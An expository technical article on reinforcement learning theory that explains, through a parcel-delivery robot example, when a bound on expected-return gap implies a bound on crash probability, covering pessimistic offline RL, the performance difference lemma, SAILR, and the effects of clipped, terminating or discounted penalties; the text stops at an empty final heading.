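# From a gap in expected return to a bound on the probability of catastrophe

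## What do a return gap and a catastrophe probability measure?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. When theorists prove guarantees about the learned behaviour, they usually show that its average reward over many runs of the task is nearly as high as that of some reference behaviour. People deciding whether to let a robot onto the pavement usually want to know how often it will do serious damage. The two quantities are connected, because a large penalty for disasters lowers the average reward of any behaviour that causes many of them. Whether a small shortfall in average reward implies a small chance of disaster depends, among other things, on the size of the penalty and the choice of reference behaviour.

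### Returns and gaps

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to customers' doors. It earns 10 for each delivery and loses 1,000 if it crashes. An episode is one complete run of the task, here one delivery. During an episode, the robot meets a series of situations (a junction, a wet kerb, a dog) and takes an action in each. The policy, π, is the rule that picks each action, possibly at random. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. For simplicity, assume that the parcel always arrives, even after a crash, and that an episode contains at most one crash. The return is then 10 without a crash and 10 − 1,000 = −990 with one.

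The same policy does not produce the same return every time. Traffic varies, and so do the conditions in which the robot sets out. The start distribution, ρ, gives the probability of each starting situation: say 80% of deliveries begin on dry streets and 20% on wet ones. The expected return J(π) averages over all of this. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, write it as

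J(π) = Σ ρ(s) · V^π(s),

where V^π(s) is the average return of episodes that start in situation s and the sum runs over all starting situations. If the robot averages 9.8 from dry streets and 7 from wet ones, its expected return is 0.8 × 9.8 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.24.

Papers use different conventions for rewards and returns, and the differences matter when applying a theorem to a real robot. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) discounts later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 would subtract about 366 from the return instead of 1,000. The robot's return here is a plain sum of rewards, as in the episodic setting of *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025). Theorists also often assume that rewards lie between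 0 and some cap. The mathematics still works, but the reader has to convert the results back to the original scale. If we rescale the robot's returns, which run from −990 to 10, to run from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.01 on the new scale is a gap of 10 on the old one, which is the whole reward for a delivery.

A return gap compares the learned policy, π, with another policy called the comparator, π_c. The comparator may be the optimal policy, which has the highest expected return, or it may be the way a careful human operator steers the robot. The suboptimality gap ε is an upper bound on J(π_c) − J(π). If the operator averages 9.5 per delivery and the learned policy averages 9.2, any ε of 0.3 or more is a valid bound. If the learned policy beats the operator, the difference is negative and every positive ε is valid.

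### The catastrophe as a yes-or-no event

A catastrophe here is an event that either happens during an episode or does not. For the delivery robot, it is a crash. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of definition for testing trained agents. Each run is marked 1 if a catastrophic failure happened and 0 if not. A policy's failure probability, called its catastrophe probability p here, is the expected value of this marker over the initial conditions and every other source of chance. In the paper's driving simulator, any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In a second task, a simulated humanoid had to stand upright, and a fall, detected by the height of its head, counted as a failure.

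The value of p depends on what counts as a catastrophe, for example whether scraping a fence does. It also depends on the unit. Uesato and colleagues use miles in their illustration. If one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles, then a car that fails with probability above 1 in 100 million per mile has a negative expected return. For the robot, the unit is the delivery, so p = 0.001 means an average of one crash per thousand deliveries, regardless of trip length.

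J and p are therefore averages over the same episodes. J averages the return, while p averages a marker that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Knowing one of them does not, in general, settle the other. Suppose that a slow robot always takes a long detour, for which the reward function charges 1 point, and never crashes. It earns 9 in every episode. A fast robot takes the direct road, earns 10 in 999 of 1,000 episodes and loses 990 in the remaining one. Its expected return is

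0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−990) = 9.99 − 0.99 = 9.

The slow robot and the fast robot have the same return gap against any comparator, but the slow robot's probability of catastrophe is p = 0 and the fast robot's is p = 0.001.

The two robots tie because the fast robot's quicker deliveries offset its crashes. Let L be the catastrophe penalty, here 1,000, and let J0 be the task return, which is the expected return before subtracting the penalty. Then J = J0 − L·p, where p is the probability of catastrophe. For the slow robot, 9 = 9 − 1,000 × 0, and for the fast robot, 9 = 10 − 1,000 × 0.001. The same J can come from different combinations of J0 and p, so bounding p from an expected return also requires a limit on the task return. A suitable comparator is one way to supply that limit.

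### Learning pessimistically from a fixed dataset

Many theorems that bound return gaps belong to offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed dataset and cannot experiment. For the robot, the dataset might be logs of past deliveries under human control, recording the situations, the actions, the rewards and what happened next. Yin and colleagues argue that most real-life problems are of this kind, because experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. However, logs cover some situations and actions poorly, and the program cannot collect more data about them.

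Suppose the logs contain many trips by the main road, with an average return of 9, and one trip through an alley, which happened to go well and returned 10. A program that picks the route with the highest average takes the alley. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a similar example, in which the best action always returns 1/2 and each of the others returns 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If an inferior action appears once in the data and happened to return 1, its average is higher than the best action's. They prove that choosing the highest average can lose a substantial amount of reward even when the best action makes up most of the dataset.

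More careful averaging does not fix this. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the optimizer's curse. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is too high on average, because searching for the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes supporting evidence from experiments in 2019. Standard algorithms trained only on a fixed dataset did worse than the policy that had collected the data, even where that policy was mediocre, and more data widened the difference.

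Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning replaces each estimate with a lower, more cautious one. The program computes the average for each action, subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the action appears more often in the data, and picks the action with the highest result. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for the main road and 600 for the alley. The main road then scores 8.5 and the alley −590, so the robot stays on the main road. In a task with many steps, an action's value must include later rewards, so the algorithm in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) works backwards from the last step. For each situation and action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation, then subtracts the penalty. It keeps the best action for each situation and moves one step earlier.

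The reason why this yields a guarantee is short enough to give in full for a task with a single step, following Jiang and Xie. Let R(a) be the true average return of action a and R⁻(a) the lower estimate, and suppose that the lower estimates really do lie at or below the truth. Let â be the action with the highest lower estimate, and a_c the comparator's action. Then

R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a_c).

The left inequality holds because the estimate for â is not above the truth, and the right one because no action has a higher lower estimate than â. It follows that

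R(a_c) − R(â) ≤ R(a_c) − R⁻(a_c).

The right side includes only the comparator's action, not the poorly explored alternatives, so the program loses at most the amount by which it undervalues the comparator. If the main road truly averages 9 and its lower estimate is 8.5, the gap against a comparator that takes the main road is at most 0.5.

The word "pessimism" can mislead here, because the penalty reflects ignorance about an average, not danger. Yin and colleagues recommend the approach for self-driving vehicles because it avoids risky manoeuvres that the training data have not sufficiently tested. That is right, but it applies only to manoeuvres that are poorly tested. An untried alley gets the same large penalty whether it is safe or deadly. If the logs record the fast robot's road in great detail, including crashes, the road's lower estimate comes close to 9, and the program has no basis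 for choosing the slow robot's detour.

### The form of the guarantee

For whole policies, the guarantee takes this form: with probability at least 1 − δ over datasets,

J(π_c) − J(π) ≤ ε.

Jiang and Xie prove a theorem of this form for any comparator that the data cover, provided that the functions the program uses to estimate values are rich enough. Jin and colleagues prove one with the optimal policy as the comparator, and their bound holds for each starting situation. In their main theorems, Rashidinejad and colleagues instead bound the gap averaged over datasets, though they also prove the high-probability version for the one-step problem. Such bounds are now routine, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a paper on reward learning, adopts a pessimistic bound of this kind as a standard result. How quickly ε shrinks as the data grow depends on the setting.

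Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, presents the (ε, δ) guarantee as what practitioners need when mistakes have serious consequences and average-case measures are inadequate. The guarantee improves on a measure that averages over a long period of learning, because it applies to the final policy. But J is itself an average over episodes, so the guarantee alone is not enough to distinguish the slow robot from the fast one.

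The data must cover the comparator, and Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this coverage with a ratio. For each pair of situation and action, they divide the frequency with which the comparator produces the pair by the pair's frequency in the data distribution. The largest ratio is the comparator's coverage coefficient, and a small coefficient means good coverage. If turning into the alley makes up 20% of the comparator's decisions and 1% of those in the logs, the coefficient is at least 20. If the logs never contain the turn, the coefficient is infinite, and Steier notes that consistent policy improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

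Two imaginary towns show why. The main road returns 9 in both. The alley is safe in the first town and returns 10, but in the second every trip through it ends in a crash and returns −990. Logs with no alley trips look the same in both towns, so the program must behave the same way in both. It falls 1 short of the best policy in the first town if it takes the main road, and 999 short in the second if it takes the alley. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a negligible gap from the best policy in both towns, and a pessimistic one takes the main road, which limits the gap to 1.

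Pessimism reduces what the dataset must cover to the comparator alone. Without it, the bounds that Jiang and Xie derive require the dataset to cover every policy the program might consider, including reckless ones. The comparator doesn't have to be optimal. If the logs contain little information about the best possible driving but plenty about a decent human operator, one can take the operator as π_c and still get a useful ε. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) calls competing with an arbitrary comparator the stronger and more desirable guarantee, but shows that it is harder to obtain when one assumes only that the program can represent the values of the optimal policy.

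The δ in these theorems is the probability allowed for drawing logs so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The catastrophe probability p is the chance that an episode run with the finished policy ends in catastrophe. A 95% confidence level in the theorem therefore doesn't mean a 5% crash rate.

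## When does a gap of ε keep the catastrophe probability below ε divided by the loss?

Suppose the logs are representative enough for the guarantee to hold, so that the learned policy's expected return is at most ε below the comparator's. A bound on p then follows in a few lines of algebra from two assumptions, one about episodes with a crash and one about episodes without one.

### The basic bound

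Sort the learned policy's episodes into those with a crash and those without. Let m_crash be the average return of the episodes with a crash and m_clear the average return of the rest. Then

J(π) = p · m_crash + (1 − p) · m_clear.

Assume that the crash-free episodes average no more than the comparator does, so m_clear ≤ J(π_c). Assume also that the episodes with a crash average at least ℓ less than the comparator, so m_crash ≤ J(π_c) − ℓ. Substituting both gives

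J(π) ≤ p · (J(π_c) − ℓ) + (1 − p) · J(π_c) = J(π_c) − p·ℓ.

Hence p·ℓ ≤ J(π_c) − J(π) ≤ ε, and therefore

p ≤ ε/ℓ.

Suppose the robot's comparator is a careful operator who never crashes and earns 10 on every delivery. A crash-free delivery cannot return more than 10, so the learned policy cannot beat the operator on crash-free deliveries. A delivery with a crash returns −990, which is 1,000 below the operator's average, so ℓ = 1,000. If the theorem gives ε = 1, then p ≤ 1/1,000, or at most one crash per thousand deliveries on average.

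The ratio does not depend on the scale of the rewards. If we rescale the returns to run from 0 to 1, ε becomes 0.001 and ℓ becomes 1, which again gives 0.1%. Theorems that use this scale are easy to read because the gap is itself the bound on the crash probability. A gap of 0.01, for example, allows a crash in one delivery out of a hundred.

If the two assumptions hold and the return guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over datasets, then the bound on p also holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Rashidinejad and colleagues' main theorems bound the gap averaged over datasets, so under the same assumptions they limit only the average of p over datasets. An unlucky dataset could still produce a robot whose p is above that limit.

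When crashes differ in severity, the safe choice for ℓ is the loss from the mildest event that counts as a catastrophe. The proof only uses the average loss, so ℓ would be 1,000 if half the crashes lowered the return by 500 and half by 1,500, but nobody knows in advance which crashes the learned policy will have. If scraping a fence counts as a catastrophe and lowers the return by only 20, then ε = 1 gives a bound of 5% on the probability of any catastrophe, although the probability of a serious crash might still satisfy the bound of 0.1%.

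### Why ε and ℓ alone cannot give a better bound

Consider a policy that draws a random number at the depot. With probability 1 − ε/ℓ it drives exactly as the operator would. Otherwise it drives into a wall, for a return ℓ below the operator's average. Its expected return is

J(π_c) − (ε/ℓ) · ℓ = J(π_c) − ε,

so its gap is exactly ε and its crash probability is exactly ε/ℓ. Any smaller bound that used only ε and ℓ would be wrong for this policy.

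The fast robot, for example, averages 9, which is 1 below the operator's average, and crashes with probability 0.1%. The slow robot has the same average but never crashes. A gap of 1 is therefore compatible with any crash probability from 0 to 0.1%, so the bound limits the crash probability but doesn't estimate it.

The result resembles Markov's inequality: if a quantity X is never negative, the probability that X is at least ℓ is at most the average of X divided by ℓ. Let X be the comparator's expected return, J(π_c), minus the learned policy's return in one episode. The average of X is the return gap. If no episode returned more than J(π_c), X would never be negative, and if every crash also made X at least ℓ, Markov's inequality would give p ≤ ε/ℓ.

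Splitting the episodes into those with and without a crash requires a weaker assumption, that the crash-free episodes return no more than J(π_c) on average. Some of them may still return more, for example on days with light traffic. This matters because J(π_c) is itself an average, so even the comparator exceeds it in some episodes whenever its returns vary.

### When crash-free episodes beat the comparator

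The assumption about crash-free episodes fails if the learned policy finds a quicker route than the comparator's. Suppose that these episodes average up to b more than the comparator, so m_clear ≤ J(π_c) + b. The same substitution now gives

J(π) ≤ J(π_c) + b − p·(ℓ + b),

and so

p ≤ (ε + b)/(ℓ + b).

The two robots show the effect of b when the slow robot is the comparator and the fast robot is the learned policy. Both average 9, so the gap is 0 and the bound ε/ℓ on the crash probability is also 0. The fast robot's crash-free deliveries return 10, which is 1 more than the slow robot's average, so b = 1. With ℓ = 9 + 990 = 999, the corrected bound is 1/1,000, which is exactly the fast robot's crash rate.

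One usually has to choose b before seeing how the learned policy behaves. A safe choice is the highest possible return for an episode minus the operator's average return. If the highest possible return is 10 and the operator averages 9.5, b is at most 0.5 and ℓ is at least 999.5. If the learned policy has a gap of at most 0.3, the bound is 0.8/1,000, or 0.08%. Dividing 0.3 by 999.5 would give about 0.03%, which is too low for a policy that earns 10 in every crash-free delivery and averages 9.2.

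Gathering more logs may shrink ε, but it doesn't change b, so the bound cannot fall below b/(ℓ + b), which is 0.05% for this operator. This floor is low because half a point is small relative to a loss of 1,000. In a task with returns between 0 and 1 and a comparator that averages 0.6, the highest possible return gives b = 0.4, and the bound cannot fall below 40% even if a catastrophe reduces the return to 0. A small gap is informative only if the loss from a catastrophe is large relative to the reward that the learned policy could gain elsewhere.

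The same formula works when b is negative. If we know that the crash-free episodes average 0.6 less than the comparator, slow driving accounts for most of a gap of 1, and the bound falls to 0.4/999.4, or about 0.04%.

Even when the learned policy copies the comparator, b may not be 0. Suppose the operator never crashes, earns 10 on dry days and 6 on wet days because wet streets take longer, and meets equally many of each, for an average of 8. The robot copies the operator but crashes on one wet day in 50, so p = 1%. Its crash-free episodes include slightly more dry days than wet ones, so they average 8.02. Each crash episode returns 6 − 1,000 = −994, so ℓ = 8 − (−994) = 1,002. The gap ε is 10, so ε/ℓ is 0.998%, just under the true probability. Setting b to the exact difference between the robot's crash-free average and the operator's average, about 0.02, makes up the shortfall.

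### Separating task return from crash risk

The wet-day correction disappears if we split the return by its source instead of sorting the episodes. For each policy, J = J0 − L·p, the task return minus the expected penalty. Writing out both sides of J(π_c) − J(π) ≤ ε gives

J0(π_c) − L·p(π_c) − J0(π) + L·p(π) ≤ ε.

Solving for the learned policy's catastrophe probability gives

p(π) ≤ p(π_c) + [ε + J0(π) − J0(π_c)]/L.

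This inequality holds regardless of how well crash-free episodes go. If ε is the exact gap instead of an upper bound, the two sides are equal. For the robot that crashes on wet days, both policies have a task return of 8 and the comparator never crashes, so the right side is 10/1,000 = 1%, which is the robot's crash probability.

The penalty L and the loss ℓ are equal in the simplest case, where the comparator never crashes and a crash affects the return only through the penalty. If a crash also destroyed the parcel, the robot would lose the 10 for the delivery as well as the 1,000 penalty, so ℓ would be 1,010 while L stayed at 1,000. In the general inequality, the lost 10 would appear as a lower task return.

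A small ε implies a small p only if three other quantities cooperate:

- **The size of L.** Everything in the square brackets is divided by L, so halving the penalty doubles the crash probability that a given gap allows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) and *ROSARL* (2023) derive how large a penalty must be for optimal behaviour to avoid danger, under assumptions about the task.
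- **The comparator's risk.** The term p(π_c) has nothing to do with ε. If the operator crashes in 0.5% of deliveries, a learned policy with no gap and the same task return also crashes in 0.5%.
- **Extra task return.** Each point by which the learned policy's task return exceeds the comparator's permits another 0.1% of crashes without widening the gap.

The extra task return is the easiest of these to overlook because it looks like good news. If a crash loses 1,000 points, a robot that learns to save time worth 2 points per delivery can crash twice per thousand deliveries and still match a safe operator's expected return. If the comparator never crashes and no policy can exceed its task return, the comparator's risk is zero and the extra task return is at most zero, so p ≤ ε/L.

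### Counting costly actions

The bounds so far treat an episode as a single unit, but we can also measure how much each action contributes to the gap. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return still obtainable from situation s. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return still to come if the robot takes action a in s and acts optimally afterwards. The difference V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the action's shortfall. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, call this difference the action's gap, but "shortfall" avoids confusion with the return gap. The shortfall is zero for an optimal action and never negative, because no action can lead to more than the highest obtainable expected return.

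The performance difference lemma adds up these costs. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) includes a version for episodes with a fixed number of steps, H. Averaged over starting situations, it reads

J(π*) − J(π) = E[ Σ (V*(s_h) − Q*(s_h, a_h)) ],

where π* is an optimal policy, the sum runs over the steps h = 1 to H, and the average is over the situations and actions that occur under the learned policy. In words, the return gap against an optimal policy equals the expected total cost of the learned policy's actions.

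The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* proves the discounted version with a telescoping sum, and the same idea works here. By definition, Q*(s_h, a_h) is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of V* in the next situation. On average, therefore, the cost of an action is

V*(s_h) − V*(s_{h+1}) − r_h,

where r_h is the reward at step h. When we add the costs over an episode, V*(s_2) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and so do all the later values up to the last step. They cancel, and nothing remains to be earned after the last step. This leaves V*(s_1) minus the sum of the rewards. The average of V*(s_1) is J(π*), and the average sum of the rewards is J(π).

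*Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits Kakade and Langford (2002) with one of the earliest statements of the lemma, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The textbook also credits them but notes that earlier analyses had used the result implicitly. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives a recent version that holds separately for each starting situation.

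The lemma attributes a drop in expected return to the action that caused it, which may come well before the crash. Suppose the robot can descend a wet slope slowly, for a certain return of 10, or quickly, with a 1% chance of a skid that always ends in a crash. If we ignore the time saved, the quick descent has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−990) = 0, which is 10 less than the slow descent. Once the robot is skidding, every steering action leads to the same crash, so none of them lowers the expected return further.

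Because no cost is negative, the lemma leads to a counting bound. Let N be the number of actions in an episode that cost at least Δ each. These actions contribute at least Δ·N to the total cost, and the other actions cannot reduce the total. If the gap against an optimal policy is at most ε, then Δ·E[N] ≤ ε, and

E[N] ≤ ε/Δ.

The probability that an episode contains at least one such action is at most the expected number of them, so it is also at most ε/Δ. Theorists use the same arithmetic to study regret, the sum of return gaps over many episodes. In one construction, Simchowitz and Jamieson write expected regret as a sum over actions, where each term is the expected number of times the learner takes the action multiplied by the return lost by taking it. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) sorts suboptimal actions into bands, each with an upper limit twice its lower limit, and bounds the number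 of actions in each band.

If an action adds q to the probability of a crash that loses L, and changes nothing else, it lowers the expected return by about qL. The reduction is smaller if the action saves time, and slightly smaller if the robot might have crashed later anyway. With ε = 1 and L = 1,000, the counting bound gives the following limits.

| Crash risk added by each action | Cost of each action | Expected number per delivery, at most | Total added crash risk, at most |
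|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% |

The total is the same in every row because q cancels: (ε/(qL)) · q = ε/L. A gap of 1 is compatible with one deliberate crash per thousand deliveries, or with ten slightly careless turns in every delivery. The action-level bound therefore gives the same ceiling on added crash risk as the episode-level one, but it also limits how often the robot takes a dangerous action without crashing. In a thousand deliveries, the robot may cut 100 corners that each carry a 1% crash risk, even if it crashes only once or not at all.

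Risks that the optimal policy also takes do not add to the gap. Suppose the slow robot's detour takes away 1.5 points instead of 1, so that the detour returns 8.5 and the direct road still averages 9. The direct road is now optimal, so a robot that always takes it has no gap, even though it crashes in one delivery out of a thousand. A robot that always takes the safe detour never crashes but has a gap of 0.5.

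The counting bound also requires the comparator to be optimal. The textbook's lemma holds for any pair of policies, but if the comparator is not optimal, an action can beat its value, and the action's shortfall relative to the comparator is then negative. For example, if a robot gains 1 point by taking a shortcut and loses 1 point through the added crash risk of cutting a corner, the total shortfall is zero even though the robot cuts the corner on every delivery.

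Another, more practical limit is that the sum counts the return lost in a situation only as often as the learned policy meets that situation. A robot that would always make a terrible choice on black ice can therefore have a small gap if it rarely meets black ice. Kakade and Langford make the related point that, in training, expected return hardly changes when a policy improves in unlikely situations.

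### A published version: Wagener, Boots and Cheng

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves a bound of this kind for a training method called SAILR. The learner in SAILR can experiment, unlike one that learns from fixed logs, but the safety proof starts from a return gap and would hold however the gap was obtained.

The method needs a backup policy that is reasonably safe from the start of an episode. For a delivery robot, the backup policy might be to brake until it stops. Whenever the learner proposes an action, SAILR estimates the chance of an unsafe outcome if the robot takes that action and then follows the backup policy, and the chance if the backup policy takes over immediately. If the first chance exceeds the second by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes control. The shielded policy is the learner's policy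 combined with these interventions.

The learner trains on a modified task in which a blocked action brings a penalty R̃ < 0 and ends all further reward. Other rewards are unchanged and lie between 0 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for a policy with a high return in the modified task. After training, the learned policy runs without the shield.

Wagener and colleagues' Proposition 7 concerns this unshielded policy. If it falls at most ε short of the best policy in the modified task, then

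unsafe probability of the learned policy ≤ unsafe probability of the shielded policy + ε/|R̃|.

The proof first divides unsafe episodes by whether the learned policy took an action that the shield would have blocked. If it took none, the shielded policy produces the same episode with at least the same probability. The learned policy's probability of an unsafe episode therefore exceeds the shielded policy's by at most the probability that the learned policy takes a blocked action.

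We still need to bound that probability, which we call P. The learned policy's return in the modified task is its ordinary reward minus |R̃|·P. Suppose we replace every blocked action with a permitted action in the same situation. The changed policy never incurs the penalty. It also gets at least as much ordinary reward, because rewards are never negative and its episodes continue where the learned policy's episodes would have stopped. The best policy's return in the modified task is therefore at least the learned policy's ordinary reward. If the learned policy's return is at most ε below the best policy's, |R̃|·P cannot exceed ε.

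In the notation of the general inequality, the penalty L is |R̃| and the "catastrophe" is a blocked action. The best policy in the modified task never takes a blocked action, so the comparator's risk is zero. Its task return is at least as high as the learned policy's, so the learned policy has no extra task return to offset penalties, and only ε/L remains in the bound. With ε = 0.01, a penalty of −1 adds at most 1 percentage point to the unsafe probability. With the penalties from two of the paper's experiments, this limit would be 0.5 percentage points for a simulated point robot (penalty −2) and 10 percentage points for a simulated running robot called half-cheetah (penalty −0.1).

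A heavier penalty also weakens the guarantee on performance in the original task, which allows a loss of up to (|R̃| + 1/(1 − γ)) times the probability that the comparator would trigger an intervention, plus ε. When Wagener and colleagues varied the penalty for half-cheetah, heavier penalties made the deployed policy safer and reduced its return, as one would expect from the two bounds.

Proposition 7 still leaves the shielded policy's own risk to be bounded, and Theorem 1 does this for R̃ = −1. The learned policy's unsafe probability is at most

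the backup policy's estimated risk + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε,

where σ allows for errors in the risk estimates. (The theorem also caps σ + η at 2γ.) The middle term can easily dominate. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies σ + η by 100, so a threshold of just 0.001 can add 10 percentage points. One version of SAILR in the point-robot experiments used η = 0.08, for which the term is 8 and the theorem gives no information about a probability. A sharper expression inside the proof still allows about 89%, even with perfect estimates and a perfectly safe backup policy. For this threshold, the evidence comes from the experiments instead. In the main ones on this robot, all three versions of SAILR did better than the competing methods on safety and return. Those versions estimated risk with a cost that rises as the robot approaches the unsafe region. When Wagener and colleagues used a cost that registers only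 actual violations, only the version with an accurate model of the robot combined high returns with safe training.

The unsafe probability in these results is also generally smaller than the catastrophe probability p, because it gives less weight to later events. Wagener and colleagues average the probability of having become unsafe within h steps over all h, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ per step, so an episode that becomes unsafe at step T counts as γ^T. With γ = 0.99, an accident at step 100 counts as 0.37 of an accident, and one at step 300 as 0.05. The unsafe probability is then the probability that an accident happens before a random stopping time, if each step has a 1% chance of being the last.

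If every accident happens by step 100, we can bound p by dividing the original bound by 0.366, which makes it about 2.7 times as large. The same adjustment applies to ε/ℓ when a theorem uses discounted returns. For a crash at step 100, ε = 1 then gives a bound of about 0.27% instead of 0.1%.

The step in the proof that replaces blocked actions works only if every situation with a blocked action also has a permitted one. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions with this property partial, and they give an example without it. An agent chooses between a safe branch worth 0 and a risky branch that gives an immediate reward of 1 but leads to a situation where every action is blocked. The risky branch is worth 1 + γR̃, which is 0.01 when R̃ = −1 and γ = 0.99, so the optimal policy always takes it. This policy has a gap of zero in the modified task, yet it takes a blocked action in every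 episode and always ends up in the unsafe region in the original task.

A larger penalty fixes this example, but no single penalty works for all such examples. If 300 steps separate the reward of 1 from the blocked situation, discounting shrinks the penalty to about 5% of its size, so R̃ must be below about −20 for the safe branch to be preferable. Longer delays require even larger penalties. The reward of 1 is again the extra task return in the general inequality, and it offsets the penalty that follows.

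SAILR's intervention rule avoids the problem by comparing each action with the backup policy in the same situation. At least one available action must be no riskier than the backup policy's average choice, so with a threshold of zero or more the rule never blocks every action. For half-cheetah, the researchers also tried a simpler rule that blocked an action if it would move part of the robot's body outside a chosen height range at the next step. This rule prevented every violation during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the shield. Wagener and colleagues think this probably happened because the rule sometimes left the robot with no permitted action. Policies trained with a rule that planned several steps ahead were consistently safe without the shield.

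## What happens when the reward understates the disaster?

The bounds so far divide the return gap by ℓ, the number of points that a crash takes away. The designer of the reward function chooses ℓ, and it may have little to do with the injuries and damage that a crash causes. For example, the designer could set the penalty for a robot that breaks a pedestrian's leg at 1,000 points or at 10.

### Clipped rewards

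Suppose an engineer finds returns of −990 hard to learn from and clips them to 0. A delivery with a crash now returns 0, while a safe delivery still returns 10. Compared with an operator who never crashes and always gets 10, ℓ falls from 1,000 to 10. A gap of ε = 1 then allows a crash in one delivery out of ten instead of one in a thousand.

Rescaling the rewards avoids this problem because it leaves the ratio ε/ℓ unchanged. Clipping shrinks the penalty for a crash relative to the reward for a delivery, and no later conversion can undo that. When a theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, it therefore matters whether the engineer rescaled or clipped them to fit that range.

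Clipping narrows the range of returns, which may also make a small gap easier to obtain from the same data. If ε fell to 0.01 as well, the ratio would again be 0.1%. But clipping doesn't reduce the task return that the learned policy can gain elsewhere. For the operator who averages 9.5 when a crash-free delivery can earn 10, that half point kept the bound from falling below 0.05% with the full penalty. With clipped returns, b = 0.5 and ℓ = 9.5, so the bound cannot fall below 0.5/10 = 5%, however small ε becomes.

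Clipping can also change which policy is best. Under the original rewards, the fast robot's direct road is better than the slow robot's detour only if the fast robot crashes in fewer than 0.1% of deliveries. Under the clipped rewards, the direct road is better as long as the robot crashes in fewer than 10%. A fast robot that crashes in 5% of deliveries then averages 9.5, half a point more than the slow robot.

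Let D be the actual harm of a crash, in the same units as the rewards. The expected harm per delivery is D·p, so p ≤ ε/ℓ gives

expected harm ≤ D·ε/ℓ.

If the reward function subtracts the full harm, so that ℓ is at least D, the expected harm is at most ε. But if a crash does 50,000 points of harm and ℓ is 1,000, a gap of 1 allows expected harm of 50 points per delivery, five times what the delivery earns. With clipped returns, the same gap allows 5,000 points.

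### Crashes that end the episode

Some tasks have no explicit penalty for a crash. The crash ends the episode, and the robot loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards. Suppose the robot drives ten blocks and earns between 0 and 1 for each, while the comparator always earns the full 10. If the robot earns nothing for the block in which it crashes, it loses 10 points by crashing in the first block and 1 point by crashing in the last. A robot that drives perfectly for nine blocks and then hits the customer's door on every trip therefore has a gap of only 1. If crashes can happen in any block, the safe choice for ℓ is 1, and ε = 1 then gives p ≤ 100%.

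*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* treats early termination with similar caution. Simulated walking robots often receive an "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step they stay upright. Thomas, Luo and Ma removed the bonus from three of their four test tasks because it would have built the safety objective into the task reward. The remaining reward was for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. A fall still ended the episode, but the reward lost then depended on how much forward movement the robot missed.

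If every step has a negative reward, a crash can even raise the return by ending the episode early. In *ROSARL*'s chain walk example, the agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. If the step into the unsafe state also gives −1, the unsafe route returns −1 and the safe route −2, so the optimal policy always takes the unsafe route. Without randomness, the safe route becomes optimal only when the reward for the unsafe step is below −2.

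Early termination can still be a sound way to set up a safe task. *MOPA*, a paper on safe reinforcement learning, defines a task with early termination that has the same optimal value function as the corresponding task with explicit constraints. But this result covers only optimal values. The robot that always crashes in the tenth block isn't optimal, and its gap in expected return is small even though it crashes on every trip.

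### Discounted penalties

Discounting reduces the penalty for a crash at step t from L to γ^t·L, which becomes very small for late crashes. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 at step 500 subtracts only about 6.6 points from the return. The bound weakens by the same factor of about 150, so ε = 1 gives a bound of about 15% instead of 0.1%. Restoring the 0.1% bound for a crash at step 500 would require a penalty of about 152,000.

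Discounting can also make a dangerous choice optimal, as in the SAILR example with a delayed penalty. If a shortcut gains 1 point immediately but adds 10 percentage points to the probability of a crash at step 500, the added risk lowers the expected undiscounted return by 100 points but the expected discounted return by only 0.66, so a policy that maximizes discounted return takes the shortcut.

A discount factor closer to 1 makes the bound much tighter. With γ = 0.999, a crash at step 500 still reduces the return by 61% of the penalty, and the bound is about 0.16%. A discounted return depends mostly on roughly the first 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. A catastrophe that takes much longer than that to build up hardly affects the return.

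If crashes can happen at any step, we can still bound the probability of an early one. If the learned policy earns no more task return than the comparator, and the comparator never crashes, the probability of a crash by step t is at most ε/(γ^t·L). For γ = 0.99, this bound is useful for the first 100 steps, where it is about 2.7ε/L, but poor for the first 500, where it is about 152ε/L.

### How large must the penalty be?

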